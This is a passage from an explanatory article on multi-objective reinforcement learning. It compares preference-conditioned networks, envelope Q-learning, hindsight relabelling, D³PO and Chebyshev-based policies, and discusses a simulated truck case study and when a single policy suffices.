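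| Conditioned network | 0.180 | 0.219 |

Separate networks did nearly as well as the conditioned network when each preference lasted long enough for training. They did worst when preferences changed constantly, because none had time to learn accurate values.

Yang and colleagues then compared the envelope update with a version of this conditioned network. Coverage measures how well the policies found match the true convex coverage set, and a perfect score is 1.

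| Problem | Measure | Ordinary update | Envelope update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure, convex | Coverage | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Fruit tree, 64 policies | Coverage | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Restaurant booking dialogue | Average utility | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario | Average utility | 162.7 | 321.2 |

Deep Sea Treasure was too easy to show a difference between the methods. The envelope update had a clearer advantage on the fruit tree, but both methods got worse when the number of optimal policies doubled to 128. The Super Mario averages come from five runs each and have large standard deviations, 78 and 147.

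### Does the behaviour follow the weights?

In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues showed that the usual measures can miss an agent's failure to respond to its weights. They trained a conditioned version of PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, on three video games with three objectives each. They tested 30 weightings and calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return, and −1 means that it always brings a lower one.

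| Game | Correlations for the three objectives |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.87, 0.73, 0.70 |
| Multiplayer battle game | 0.74, 0.52, 0.06 |
| Snake | 0.96, −0.16, −0.66 |

A user of the Snake agent who raised the weight on the last objective would usually get less of it. The researchers suspect a problem in the design of that reward. But ordinary PPO, which ignores the weights, beat the conditioned agent on both hypervolume and expected utility in Snake and the battle game. In the battle game, PPO's expected utility was 2.31, compared with 1.69 for the conditioned agent. Learning many behaviours at once can therefore reduce performance by more than the added flexibility is worth.

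Expected utility can also overstate the performance of conditioned agents, because it scores each weighting by the best result in the agent's set, even if the agent produced that result when given different weights.

A correlation below 1 doesn't prove that an agent has failed, however. A perfect agent in the original Deep Sea Treasure, tested at 11 evenly spaced weights, would score only 0.67 because nine of the weightings lead to the same trip. A strongly negative correlation is stronger evidence of failure, because when an agent maximises a weighted sum, raising one weight while keeping the others in proportion never reduces the return on that objective.

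#### How relabelling can narrow the range

Replaying experience under other preferences makes training more efficient, but the choice of preferences matters. Some methods record the trade-off the agent achieved as if the user had requested it. The idea comes from training robots to reach goals, where if an arm misses its target and touches another spot, the trainer can treat that spot as the goal, since the arm did reach it. But a trade-off the agent happened to achieve may not be the best one for any user.

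Suppose an untrained submarine is given a weight of 0.9 on treasure but ends up at the smallest treasure. With both objectives rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the trip scores 0 on treasure and 1 on time, so relabelling records it as if all the weight had been on time. If most early trips end this way, the network gets little training for users who want treasure.

In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) tested hindsight relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks. Relabelling reduced performance in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task and improved it in one. In those 19, the agent's utility fell below 90% of its level without relabelling for an average of 69% of possible preferences.

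The remedy mixes the two preferences, with 75% of the requested weights and 25% of the achieved ones. The submarine's trip would count as a request with a treasure weight of 0.675. Mixing reduced the share of preferences abandoned from 69% to 6% and restored performance in 16 of the 19 harmed cases, but made one previously unaffected case worse. The tests covered only two or three objectives. They also aren't evidence against envelope Q-learning, which replays experience under randomly drawn weights.

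#### Rewarding different behaviour for different weights

D³PO, the February 2026 algorithm by Ambadkar and colleagues that keeps a separate advantage for each objective, also tries to stop the network from giving every user the same behaviour. During training, it compares the action probabilities for weights $\mathbf{w}$ with those for slightly different weights $\mathbf{w}'$ and adds the penalty

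$$\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathbf{w}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathbf{w}'}) - \alpha\,\lVert \mathbf{w} - \mathbf{w}' \rVert_1\big)^2,$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty is zero when the difference in behaviour is proportional to the difference in weights.

On a two-objective simulated humanoid task, D³PO had a hypervolume of 4.03 × 10⁵, compared with 2.08 × 10⁵ for the best competing method. Without either the penalty or the late weighting of objectives, the network produced only a single trade-off on this task. On a building-control problem with nine objectives, D³PO's hypervolume was 22% higher than the best competing method's, but its expected utility was less than 2% higher. Three of the five competing methods had not finished after five days.

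The penalty pushes the policies for different weights apart, even when the same behaviour is best for both. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, for example, users with treasure weights of 0.30 and 0.35 should get exactly the same trip. A broad range of behaviours helps users only if the extra behaviours are better for some of them.

### A conditioned policy without weighted sums

D³PO, envelope Q-learning and the conditioned network all use weighted sums, so even with perfect training they cannot reach most points on some Pareto fronts. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses the smooth Chebyshev function instead. A Pareto coverage set contains a best policy for every utility function that increases with each objective, so it is generally larger than a convex coverage set.

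Kubo and colleagues prove that each set of positive weights selects exactly one vector of average returns, that this vector changes gradually with the weights, and that every Pareto-optimal vector can be reached this way. A user can therefore explore the trade-offs by adjusting the weights, without the jumps that weighted sums cause.

Their algorithm repeatedly turns the problem into an ordinary one. At each round, it uses the slopes of the Chebyshev function at the current average returns as temporary weights and calculates Q-values for the resulting scalar reward. It then updates the policy according to

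$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_{k+1}(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Better actions become more likely, while the factor $\pi_k$ keeps the new policy close to the old one. The error in the final score shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of rounds.

On eight tasks with discrete actions, the neural-network version had an average rank of 1.75 among six methods for hypervolume, compared with 3.75 for the best method from other researchers. Its lead in expected utility was much smaller, 3.12 against 3.38, and well within the margin of error. The proofs cover only problems with finitely many states and actions, and they don't cover neural networks. They also concern average returns and allow random policies, so a user who wants the same result every time may get results that vary by chance.

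### A truck with costs in euros

In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained a single policy, conditioned on preference weights, to choose a simulated truck's speed, following distance and lane on a motorway. The objectives were safety, the driver's pay and energy use, all measured in money. The safety objective combined the revenue from completing the trip with the cost of a collision. They chose the training weights with a version of linear support, and used earlier weights for half of the training so that the network would not forget them.

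The researchers tested 500 weightings at each of three traffic levels. They also checked the results against a formula for a truck at constant speed. The formula gives a lowest total cost of €3.68 for 3 kilometres, at 24.04 metres per second. The cheapest learned behaviour matched this cost per metre to the nearest hundredth of a cent at all three traffic levels.

The results are weaker evidence of safety. The published trade-offs include only policies without collisions, but each policy drove just five test trips, and a policy that crashes on one trip in ten would pass such a test 59% of the time. A handwritten filter also blocked unsafe lane changes, and removing it left fewer collision-free policies.

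A haulier who pays all these costs at fixed prices already knows the weights and could train one policy on total profit. The conditioned policy is useful when wages or energy prices differ between routes, because the haulier can enter each route's prices without retraining.

### When to train a single policy anyway

Preparing many behaviours only postpones the need for a preference. The user still has to enter weights, pick a policy or score some episodes. Expressing a preference is easier after training, because the user can compare real outcomes. But the prepared behaviours may not include the outcome they want, especially if the method relies on weighted sums.

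If the preference is known and unlikely to change, a single-policy method devotes all its training to the one policy the user needs. Such a method is also enough when the preference is uncertain but every plausible weighting leads to the same policy.

Even when the best policy varies, a conditioned network can serve users worse on average than a single policy would. This happens when its average shortfall from separately trained policies exceeds the average regret from using one policy for everyone. On the original map, with treasure weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shortfall of just over 2% would be enough.

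A single policy also makes more sense when preferences rarely change. If training a conditioned network takes as much compute as ten ordinary runs, a designer who expects two changes of preference can retrain after each one and use less than a third of that compute, provided the user can wait for the retraining.

Users who judge each episode by a non-linear utility need a single-policy method because the conditioned methods above optimise weighted sums or, in Kubo and colleagues' case, a function of average returns.

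A single policy is also easier to test before use. With 2,500 test trips, the truck's designers could test 500 weightings five times each or one policy 2,500 times. If that one policy had no collisions, they could be 95% confident that its collision rate was below about 0.12% in the simulated conditions. With only five collision-free trips for a weighting, they could be 95% confident only that its rate was below about 45%.
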